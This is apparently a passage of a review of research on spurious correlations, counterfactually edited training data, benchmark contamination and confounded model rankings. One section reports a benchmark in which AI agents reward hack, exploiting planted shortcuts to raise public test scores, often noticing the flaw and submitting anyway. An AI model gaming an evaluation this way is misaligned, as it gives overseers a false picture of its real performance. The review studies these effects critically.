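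Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained, using tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions and answers. In one test, they used synonyms to reword instructions for classifying the sentiment of tweets. OLMo-2 7B scored 0.85 with the instructions classed as familiar and 0.48 with the others, GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 with both. OLMo-2 is the only one of these models confirmed to have trained on the tasks, and the researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative.

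How they classed the instructions is also a problem. They counted an instruction as familiar for an item if the model answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar otherwise. A model that fails with one instruction will probably also fail with a lightly reworded version, whatever the reason. A gap could therefore appear even without any link between structure and subject.

### Correlations of different strengths

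Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, varied the strength of a planted correlation. They invented 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute, and otherwise its value was random. They then trained small models from scratch on biographies of half of these people.

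They also trained the models to answer "I don't know" to questions about people not in the biographies. As ρ increased, the models gave this answer less often and invented an attribute instead, and recalled fewer facts about people who were in the biographies. Larger models had the same problem, but the largest had only about a billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show what happens at the scale of today's leading models.

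Methods for detecting invented answers also became less reliable. Some use the probabilities a model assigns to its answer, and others use a classifier applied to the model's internal activations. Several worked well when ρ was 0, but most did badly when it was 0.9. The same happened when the researchers further trained an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model on the invented biographies.

Confidence is a poor guide here. Suppose that 90% of people with a certain surname were born in the same city. A model that names this city for every unfamiliar person with that surname will be right about 90% of the time, so high confidence is reasonable on average. But the model will be just as confident about the people born elsewhere. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified type of model. If a cue matches the label 99% of the time, a model of this type that generalises well will be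 about as confident on new inputs with the cue as on inputs it was trained on.

The researchers then tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models on factual questions. Nobody outside the companies can set ρ for such models, so they estimated the strength of an association from how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. When this overlap was high, the models were more confident and more consistent, and errors by the two smaller models were harder to detect. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with planted correlations, because overlap is not random. Two things may often appear together because they are related, in which case a wrong answer may be more plausible.

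### Reviews and NLI items with reversed labels

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, tried to remove correlations that were already in the data. They paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of IMDb film reviews, keeping the text coherent and making only the necessary changes. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" into "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic".

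A word that an editor leaves unchanged appears once with each label, so it no longer predicts the label in the combined data. In the original reviews, "horror" was associated with negative sentiment and "romantic" with positive. These associations reversed in the revised reviews and cancelled out in the combined set. This balances the data more selectively than the methods Schwartz and Stanovsky criticised, because words that editors use to change the sentiment can keep their association with the label.

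The table gives the accuracy of two classifiers. The first is a support vector machine that assigns a fixed weight to each word in a review.

| Training reviews | Word weights, original test | Word weights, revised test | BERT, original test | BERT, revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revisions | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
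| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The word-weighting classifier did no better than chance on revisions when trained on originals, and only slightly better than chance on originals when trained on revisions. BERT lost much less accuracy, perhaps because it had already been trained on a large amount of other text. Training on both sets gave high accuracy on both, though accuracy on the originals was up to two points lower than after training on the same number of ordinary reviews.

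A high score on revised reviews could partly come from learning the editors' style, since BERT could tell revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. Text from other sources is a better test. BERT trained on the combined set scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews, 82.9% on tweets and 89.4% on Yelp reviews, compared with 80.0%, 79.3% and 85.3% when trained on 3,400 ordinary reviews.

For NLI, workers edited each SNLI item to fit each of its two other possible labels, once by changing the hypothesis and once by changing the premise. For a premise about an older man with glasses, one worker changed the contradiction "The man has no glasses" to the entailment "The man wears glasses". Other workers checked the labels. This produced four edited items for each original, or 6,664 for training. The whole project cost $10,778.

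A model that reads only the hypothesis should do badly on the items with edited premises, because its answer stays the same when the premise changes. Each hypothesis appears with two new premises, one for each of the two labels the original item did not have. If the model got the original item right, it gets both new ones wrong. If it got the original wrong, it gets exactly one of them right. A model that scores 69.0% on the originals should therefore score about (100 − 69.0)/2, or 15.5%, on the new items. Kaushik and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only model on all of SNLI, and it scored 69.0% on the originals and 15.4% on the new items.

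BERT received both sentences but also scored poorly on the edited premises. After training on all of SNLI, it scored 90.4% on the original items and 54.3% on those with edited premises. Training on only 8,300 ordinary items gave 77.8% and 44.6%, while training on a mix of 8,300 original and edited items gave 73.5% and 64.6%. The edited data made BERT much better at classifying items with changed premises, but the test items came from the same editing process as the training items.

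### Edited pairs compared with ordinary data

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and edited NLI items, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI items, or on only the 1,700 originals that the workers had edited. They then measured accuracy on MultiNLI, which uses text from other sources.

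Adding the edited items to the 1,700 originals raised accuracy, but no more than adding the same number of ordinary items did. Edited items add less variety because they repeat most of the original text. The combined set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. If editing an item takes a worker as long as writing a new one, as Huang and colleagues assume, the edits offer no clear advantage as training data. The researchers still think such edits are useful for testing, as in contrast sets.

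One test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation word without changing the correct answer. On this test, RoBERTa did worse after training on the combined set of original and edited data than after training on either of the other sets, including the originals alone.

### How incomplete edits can hide useful features

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. In one item, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something". Changing "eating" to "drinking" turns the entailment into a contradiction. Only the verb differs, so a model that weighs single words learns to use the verb and ignore everything else. It will then miss the contradiction in "The three children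 near the lady are eating something", because it has learned to ignore the number.

They work this out for a linear model. Let the label y be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let an item's features be x = yμ plus random noise with variance 1. The vector μ = (μᵣ, μₛ) has a useful part and a spurious part, each of length 1. Fitting a linear model to y by least squares gives the weights

w = μ/(1 + ‖μ‖²) = (μᵣ/3, μₛ/3),

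so the model relies on the spurious features as much as on the useful ones.

A complete edit changes all the useful features to values typical of the other label, leaves the spurious ones alone and reverses the label. It turns (x, y) into (x − 2y(μᵣ, 0), −y). In the combined data, the spurious features have the same average under both labels. The weights become (μᵣ/2, 0), so the model no longer uses the spurious features, and nobody has to identify them.

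Suppose that editors change only some of the useful features. Let μ₁ be the part of μᵣ that they change, and let a = ‖μ₁‖² be its share of the useful signal. The weights for the edited features become μ₁/(1 + a). The unedited useful features have the same average under both labels, so their weights are zero, as are those of the spurious features.

We can compare the three models on new data where the spurious features are unrelated to the label. The mean squared error, which would be 1 for a model that always predicts zero, is

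- 1/2 after training with complete edits;
- 2/3 after training without edits;
- 1/(1 + a) after training with incomplete edits.

If the editors change features that carry a quarter of the useful signal, the error is 0.8, so the edits make the model worse. This happens whenever a is below 1/2. Joshi and He give a threshold of about 0.767, but their stated assumptions lead to 1/2. Under either threshold, edits can harm the model if they miss enough of the useful features.

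To look for this effect in practice, they sorted the edits in Kaushik and colleagues' NLI data by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on edits of each type. For comparison, they trained RoBERTa on 1,400 ordinary SNLI items instead.

| Training data | Tested on replaced words | Tested on insertions | Tested on changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
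| Ordinary items | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Training on replaced words or insertions helped with the same type of edit but lowered accuracy on the other types shown. Training on replaced phrases, a broader category, did less harm. In a similar experiment with yes/no questions, however, training on one type of edit usually helped with others too. Using more types of edit with the same amount of data raised accuracy on MultiNLI.

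The benefit also depended on the model and the amount of data. BERT scored about the same on MultiNLI with edited data (60.2%) as with ordinary data (59.7%), but RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored lower with edited data (70.0%) than with ordinary data (73.8%). Edited data stopped being an advantage once the training set reached around 2,000 items.

Joshi and He also found that the edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. On MultiNLI items that contained a negation word but were not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data. Inserting "not" is an easy way for an editor to create a contradiction, as it was for the workers who wrote SNLI. Edited premises balance the labels for each original hypothesis, but each edited hypothesis appears only once, with the label its editor was aiming for.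 The edited data can therefore weaken hypothesis cues overall and still strengthen the negation cue. The edits also strengthened the link between word overlap and entailment.

### Changing the cue and keeping the label

An alternative is to keep the label and change a feature that should not affect it. Someone must identify that feature in advance, but editors don't have to find every useful feature. Feder and colleagues used this approach on clinical notes, changing the caregiver's writing style.

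Their main experiment estimated how another caregiver would have written a patient's discharge summary, using numerical representations of the notes instead of text. They matched the patient to one with similar medication and laboratory results whose summary the other caregiver had written. They then measured the change from that second patient's earlier note to the summary, and added it to the first patient's earlier note to get the estimate. The method assumes that the change would have been the same for both patients.

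They trained a classifier to find medical conditions in notes from one hospital database and tested it on notes from hospitals it had not seen. Compared with training on only the original notes, the added examples raised precision by more than seven points and recall by more than eight. Asking a language model for extra examples without matching patients helped most on notes from the original database, but on notes from other hospitals it helped less than any other method, including reweighting the data and penalties derived from causal graphs. Hospitals differ in more than their caregivers' styles, so the gain may not come entirely from ignoring style.

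In a second experiment, the researchers selected restaurant reviews from CEBaB so that mentioning food had a correlation of 0.72 with the rating, then had a language model write versions of each review that did and did not mention food. Training with these guided versions raised accuracy from 64% to 75% on data where the correlation had changed, while unguided examples from a language model lowered it to 62%. On the original reviews, which had no planted correlation to remove, the guided method made almost no difference (84%, compared with 85% without it).

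*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) applied a similar idea to a more recent language model, Qwen2.5-3B. In its causal graph, the events in a question and its logical structure both affect the wording, but only the structure determines the answer. Gui and Ji therefore had GPT-4o-mini replace the events with symbols and assigned random letters to the symbols before training. The table shows accuracy on PrOntoQA, a test of logical deduction, when the model wrote out its reasoning. Some test questions agree with common sense and others contradict it.

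| Training | Agrees with common sense | Contradicts common sense |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary examples | 99.5% | 70.8% |
| 100 examples with letters | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| 90% of the data, ordinary | 100% | 74.0% |
| 90% of the data, with letters | 99.5% | 93.0% |

Adding much more ordinary training data hardly helped with questions that contradict common sense, presumably because it did not discourage the model from using familiar associations. But GPT-4o-mini also replaced the events in the test questions with letters, so the model never saw the misleading words, and the results do not show that it had learned to ignore them. On CLadder, the letters helped when the model was trained on 100 examples but not when it was trained on 90% of the data. With the larger training set, the versions with and without letters both scored about 95% on questions that contradict common sense.

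### Optional shortcuts for AI agents

An AI agent that builds a predictive model can choose whether to use a shortcut in the data. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three tasks in which they wrote and revised a program to predict a target from 50 numerical features, aiming for the best score on a public test set. Each task had a planted shortcut that raised this score but did not work on a hidden test set.

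In the first task, many rows of data came from the same source, such as a device. The target for a row from source e was

y = βᵀx + bₑ + noise,

where x contains the features and bₑ is a fixed amount for that source. The features cannot predict bₑ, but an agent can estimate it by averaging the source's targets in the training data. This works on the public test set, which has the same sources, but not on the hidden one, which has new ones. In the second task, each public test row had near-copies in the training data with the same target. The third task had random labels, so any consistent score above 50% had to come from fitting the public test set.

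Seven agents each did 180 runs, and two language models judged whether the submitted programs relied on a shortcut. The judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking, meaning that a program raises its score without achieving the intended goal. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate (76.1%) and Kimi K2.5 the lowest (20.8%), but Kimi logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. By task, the rate was 82.5% with shared sources, 72.5% with near-copies and 16.3% with random labels. The rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000.

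The judges' definition of reward hacking also covered ordinary optimisation that produces a score which does not carry over to the hidden data, so these rates do not measure intent. Averaging a device's earlier readings is sensible if the same devices will appear again, and in half of the runs the instructions did not warn against it. The other half are stronger evidence because their instructions warned against overlapping sources and duplicates. The judges still classified 54.0% of those runs as reward hacking, compared with 60.2% without the warning. The warning reduced GPT-5.4's rate by 24.4 points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points.

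Most agents usually noticed the shortcuts they used, but they did not always treat them as a problem. In runs where both judges found reward hacking, another language model looked for signs that the agent had noticed the shortcut, and found them at least 88% of the time for every agent except Kimi. In 34.7% of these runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned whether its method was valid but submitted the program anyway. DeepSeek did so in only 1.1% and usually described the shortcut as a successful strategy.

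## Comparing many models: confounded rankings and naturally different data

When researchers plant a shortcut, they choose what each model trains on. They have no such control over the models on a leaderboard, which lists many models' benchmark scores, so its data is observational. Models that differ in the tested skill also differ in size, in how much they were trained on the task, and sometimes in whether their training data included the test items. Scores also depend on how the evaluator runs the test.

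### Training on the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about evaluation tasks during training. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer data to the training text, or choose the text by how much it raises benchmark scores. This differs from contamination because the model need not see any test items. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it confounds comparisons when some models have had more of it than others.

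They tested 56 base models, which have had only their initial training on large amounts of text (pretraining). They divided the models at November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention such practices, and fitted the regression

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + noise.

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, r is chance accuracy, and cₑ is the value of log C at which models begin to do better than chance. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. θ was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

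The researchers then gave every model the same further training and tested it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K they used about 600,000 maths problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and θ was no longer distinguishable from zero on either benchmark.

In their causal graph, a model's generation (N) affects its computation (C) and its amount of task training (T), and all three affect its accuracy. Developers rarely publish enough information to measure T, but an evaluator can set it by training every model on the same task data, which is the intervention do(T = t). Any difference in accuracy between generations that remains is a direct effect of generation, and the part that disappears is the effect through task training. The table gives both effects in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

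| Effect of being a newer model | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Through task training | 7.1 (1.8) | 16.8 (3.2) |
| Direct | −0.4 (0.9) | 0.0 (3.2) |

The direct effect on GSM8K is uncertain by about six points either way, so the newer models may have improved moderately for other reasons.

The intervention equalises T only if the models train until more practice no longer helps. Otherwise, those that started with more practice would stay ahead. Accuracy still rose with pretraining computation after the extra training, so the training had not made all the models alike. As a further check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained copies of the older models on task data. The copies then differed from the originals much as newer models differed from older ones, and the gap closed when both groups received more training.

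Contamination could also have favoured newer models, but an experiment with question formats suggests that it wasn't the main cause. ARC and HellaSwag are usually scored by taking the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and newer models had no significant advantage in this format. When the researchers listed the same answers as lettered options, as MMLU does, newer models were far ahead. When they removed the lettered options from MMLU, the newer models' advantage disappeared. The newer models were evidently better at answering questions in multiple-choice format, but didn't necessarily know more.

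The adjustment worked less well on two harder benchmarks, reducing the newer models' advantage by 19% on MMLU-Pro and by 33% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Both remaining gaps were statistically significant. The training questions mostly had four options, while MMLU-Pro questions have ten. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining gap fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. This supports their view that the training questions had not matched the test closely enough, though a real improvement could account for part of the gap.

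Giving the models equal practice also changed their rankings on GSM8K, by an average of 7.7 places and by 21 places for one model. Before the adjustment, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than the Llama 2 and Pythia models for the same amount of computation, but afterwards the three families followed much the same trend.

The "emergence" in the paper's title refers to abilities that seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Older models did no better than chance on MMLU until they reached roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B (6.9 billion parameters). After practice on 64,000 examples, they began to improve at around the scale of Pythia 410M (410 million parameters). Small models may therefore have some of the tested knowledge before they can handle the format.

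The ordinary score is still relevant to someone who will use a model as released, because they benefit from any practice it has had. The adjusted score is better for choosing a base model to train further or for judging whether a new pretraining method is an improvement.

### Practice without a training set

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) recommend training every model on the same practice data as a standard part of benchmarking, because benchmarks of similar skills often rank models differently. But suitable practice data can be hard to find. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending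 on the dataset.

Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards. In the first stage, the model trains on one problem with a known answer, which mainly teaches it the format. In the second, it answers each benchmark question 32 times and receives a reward whenever an answer matches its most common one. This stage uses the test questions but not their reference answers. Training on test questions could contaminate the results, so Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same.

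The correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, a multiple-choice maths benchmark, rose from 0.58 to 0.91 after this training. Wang and Heckel then compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had trained to reason better. Those versions' published scores were 27 points higher on average, but the gap almost disappeared after the extra training. A base model's published score can be very misleading. For example, a smaller Llama model had a published score of 0.6% on MATH500, compared with 50.0% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. After the extra training, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%.

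Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. But the published scores came from other teams' tests, so some of the narrowing may be due to testing every model in the same way. Familiarity is also hard to separate from ability here. Several of the better versions were made by reinforcement learning on maths problems, and the base model may have caught up because it received similar training. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill versions, which learned from a stronger model's answers, kept their lead, so the procedure does not remove every difference.

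The second stage can also go wrong. On a medical diagnosis benchmark, one small model that skipped the first stage learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. Its answers agreed with each other, so it earned the full reward even though its accuracy was 25%. The method is also unsuitable for tasks such as programming, where two correct answers may look very different.

### Test items in the training data

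Equal practice cannot correct for a model that has memorised the test. In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported unusually direct evidence of contamination in base models. The researchers gave four models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any options or context, and the reference answer, and none of it had been in the prompt.

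Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, including a misspelling of "example". It also reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K and 34.6% of the main set of GPQA, a restricted-access benchmark of graduate-level science questions. The researchers recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | Ordinary average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
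|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. But the last column does not estimate how the models would have scored without contamination, because a model might have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.66% (six of 164 problems), even though it solved all six problems it had not reproduced. On GSM8K, the published figures imply that it solved about 92% of the leaked problems and 86% of the others.

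This could mean that memorisation added only a few points, or that ERNIE had also memorised many of the other problems but didn't write them out in full. To measure the effect of contamination, researchers would need to train a copy of the model without the test items, or test the original on new problems of the same difficulty.

Signs of contamination also appear in models after later stages of training. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, requires a four-part harmony. A hidden test checks that each voice stays within a set range, but the task doesn't give the ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges correctly. While solving tasks normally, it mentioned apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. These counts are weaker evidence of contamination than word-for-word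 copies of test items, because a language model classified the hidden rules and an agent could guess some of them from convention.

### Varying the test set-up

Even two models with the same training can be hard to compare, because their scores depend on the evaluator's choices. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Shah and Chaudhari, 2025) replaced the fixed prompts of HELM, a widely used evaluation framework, with prompts built by a more systematic method. Scores rose by 6% on average, and model rankings changed on five of seven benchmarks.

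*Beyond Benchmarks*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, extends this approach to the whole test set-up. It varies prompts, decoding settings (which control how a model picks each word) and the form of the questions, among other things. These choices alone changed accuracy by up to 70% and could reverse the ranking of models. The 70% figure is a maximum, so it doesn't show how much scores differ between set-ups that evaluators would normally use.

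The study uses a factorial design, which tests combinations of choices instead of changing one at a time. For example, an evaluator might either ask a model to answer directly or let it reason first, and set either a short or a long limit on response length.

| | Short limit | Long limit |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 50% | 52% |
| Reasons first | 20% | 80% |

The main effect of a choice is its average effect over the settings of the other choices. Reasoning lowers accuracy by 30 points under the short limit, because the model often runs out of space before it reaches an answer, and raises it by 28 points under the long limit. The main effect of reasoning is the average of −30 and +28, or −1 point. A longer limit raises accuracy by 2 points without reasoning and by 60 points with it, so its main effect is +31 points.

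An interaction means that the effect of one choice depends on another. Here the effect of reasoning differs by 58 points between the two limits, which can't be seen from its main effect of −1. An evaluator who started from direct answers with a short limit and changed one thing at a time would see a gain of 2 points from the longer limit and a loss of 30 from reasoning, and would never test the two together, which scores 80%.

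Interactions can also involve the model itself. Suppose a second model reasons more briefly and scores 70% under both limits. It beats the first model by 50 points under the short limit and loses to it by 10 under the long one. Each ranking is correct, but only for the limit under which it was measured.

The evaluator sets these choices, so differences between set-ups are effects of interventions, and a developer's decisions can't confound them. The study's project site, BenchCouncil's *LLM Evaluatology*, describes ten components of an evaluation. Even two settings for each would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to run for every model, so the researchers test a sample. The main effects also depend on which settings go into the average. If nobody would use the short limit in practice, including it makes reasoning look useless even though it helps.

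*Beyond Benchmarks* also changes the questions themselves and treats failure on a slightly altered question as a sign of memorisation. This inference is open to the same objections as GSM-Symbolic, since a model may fail because the altered question is harder or less clear.

### A causal model of a leaderboard

Most researchers can't afford to retrain models to find out how one ability affects another. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) tries to work this out from existing scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which cover more than 1,500 models and six benchmarks. Most of these models were made by fine-tuning, or further training, one of a few base models.

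The base model is a confounder in this data. Versions of a strong base model tend to do better at both maths and following instructions than versions of a weak one, so the two abilities would correlate across the leaderboard even if improving one never improved the other. The researchers therefore analysed the versions of each base model separately and looked for a structure common to all the base models.

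They assume that a few hidden abilities, z, produce the scores, x. The abilities are weighted sums of the scores, z = Hx, with the same weights H for every base model. Each ability in turn is a weighted sum of the abilities that cause it, plus an independent influence of its own:

zᵢ = Σ wⱼᵢ zⱼ + εᵢ,

where the sum is over the causes of zᵢ. The weights wⱼᵢ may differ between base models. In matrix form, ε = Bₖz = BₖHx for base model k, and if the abilities are listed with causes before effects, Bₖ has only zeros above its diagonal.

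Independent component analysis, a standard statistical method, can estimate the product BₖH from the scores because it searches for combinations of scores that are independent of each other. With only one base model, many different pairs of Bₖ and H could give that product. But H has to be the same for every base model, so comparing several base models narrows the possibilities and reveals the causal order.

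For versions of four Llama and Qwen base models, three abilities accounted well for the benchmark scores. The first mostly matched BBH and MMLU-Pro, two benchmarks of general reasoning and knowledge; the second matched IFEval, a test of following instructions; and the third matched hard maths problems. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues infer that general problem-solving affects instruction-following, which affects maths.

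This conclusion depends on several assumptions that the scores alone can't confirm:

- Each benchmark must measure the same mixture of abilities for every base model. If Llama models lose marks in maths for badly formatted answers and Qwen models don't, this fails.
- All the relations must be linear, although accuracy can't go above 100%.
- The separate influences on each ability must be independent. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a mixture of instructions and maths problems improves both at once, which can look like one ability causing the other.
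- The versions on the leaderboard must not be a misleading selection. People may be more likely to submit a model that does well on at least one benchmark.

Even if all of this holds, the method can't fully identify the later abilities. The data would fit equally well if some multiple of the first ability were added to the second, so the label "instruction-following" is partly the researchers' interpretation.

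When Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues added two smaller base models, the first ability became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction-following. They therefore concluded that the link from the first ability to the second is more sensitive to the choice of base models than the link from the second to the third.

The researchers tested that second link with an intervention, fine-tuning three base models on about 500 instruction-following examples. The models' scores on hard maths problems rose. This agrees with the causal model, though fine-tuning may change more than one ability. They suggest that some gains in maths scores after fine-tuning come from better instruction-following rather than better mathematical reasoning. The Llama model's rise from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH500 after brief practice is consistent with this explanation.

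### Does passing artificial tests predict accuracy on new data?

Researchers can also use large collections of models to test whether robustness to artificial edits carries over to naturally different data, such as text from another website. The counterfactual invariance theorem may not apply to such data, because it covers only shifts in which a spurious association changes and the rest of the data-generating process stays the same, whereas natural data can change in many ways at once.

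The most systematic early evidence comes from image recognition. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 models in 213 conditions. Some conditions were artificial, such as added blur or noise, and others were natural, such as newly collected photographs or video frames.

More accurate models usually do better on new data too, so Taori and colleagues measured what they call effective robustness:

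ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the original test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new data, and β gives the accuracy expected on the new data for a given acc₁, based on ordinary models. Suppose that ordinary models with 80% on the original test score 68% on the new photographs. A model that also scores 80% on the original test but 71% on the new photographs has an effective robustness of three percentage points. If a model improves from 76% to 80% on the original test, and by the expected amount on the new photographs, its effective robustness has not changed.

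Robustness to artificial changes in the data often gave little or no robustness to natural ones. Most methods designed to make models robust had no effect on how well they handled natural changes. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but left most of the performance gap in place.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that the two accuracies often had a nearly linear relation after a transformation that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. This held for many types of model and several kinds of images, including satellite pictures and wildlife photographs. It failed for some artificial corruptions of small images and for detecting tumours in tissue samples from different hospitals.

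Results are similar in question answering. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues wrote new test sets for SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia. Models did about as well on new Wikipedia passages as on the old ones, but their average scores fell by 3.8 points on newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. People's scores hardly fell. A model can therefore rank well on both old and new data and still be much less accurate on the new data.

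*Exploring the Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compared more than 350 models on 16 datasets. In many cases, accuracy on the original data was enough to predict accuracy on other datasets, regardless of the model's design. Training methods intended to increase robustness made no significant difference. But models that answered from a prompt, with few or no examples, were more robust than models fine-tuned on the original dataset. This is likely because fine-tuning also teaches a model the habits of that dataset's writers.

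The pattern is less regular across other language tasks. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used 20 datasets covering five tasks, including sentiment analysis and NLI. As accuracy on the original data increased, accuracy on new data sometimes rose steadily, sometimes changed slope partway, and sometimes fell before it rose. Fine-tuned models did better than large language models on the original data, but large models given examples in the prompt did better on the new data.

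A shortcut can produce such exceptions. In the first section's hypothetical benchmark, the model that reads only the word "not" scores slightly higher than the model that does the task. On data where the cue is usually wrong, it scores far lower, so a line through the two models' scores slopes downward. If the cue is as reliable in the new data as in the benchmark, the models keep their order and the line slopes upward.

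*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to existing research. It shows that if a shift tests reliance on spurious correlations, accuracy on the old and new data should not have a strong positive correlation. Most benchmarks that researchers use for this purpose do have one. The straight lines are therefore good evidence that accuracy carries over to many kinds of new data, but weak evidence that shortcuts are harmless.

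Models with almost the same ordinary accuracy can also differ greatly when a shortcut fails. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI, changing only the random elements of training. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI's development set, but on HANS items that swap subject and object, they scored from 0% to 66.2%. The MultiNLI scores did not reveal this difference, though because HANS is artificial, the result does not show how much the copies would differ on ordinary text.

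Newly written questions offer a natural comparison for recent language models and also limit contamination. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new problems written to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to drop more, as one would expect if they had partly memorised it. The leading models of the time dropped very little, so their GSM8K scores were a good guide to their performance on new problems of the same kind. This is a much smaller change in data than the one from Wikipedia to Amazon reviews.
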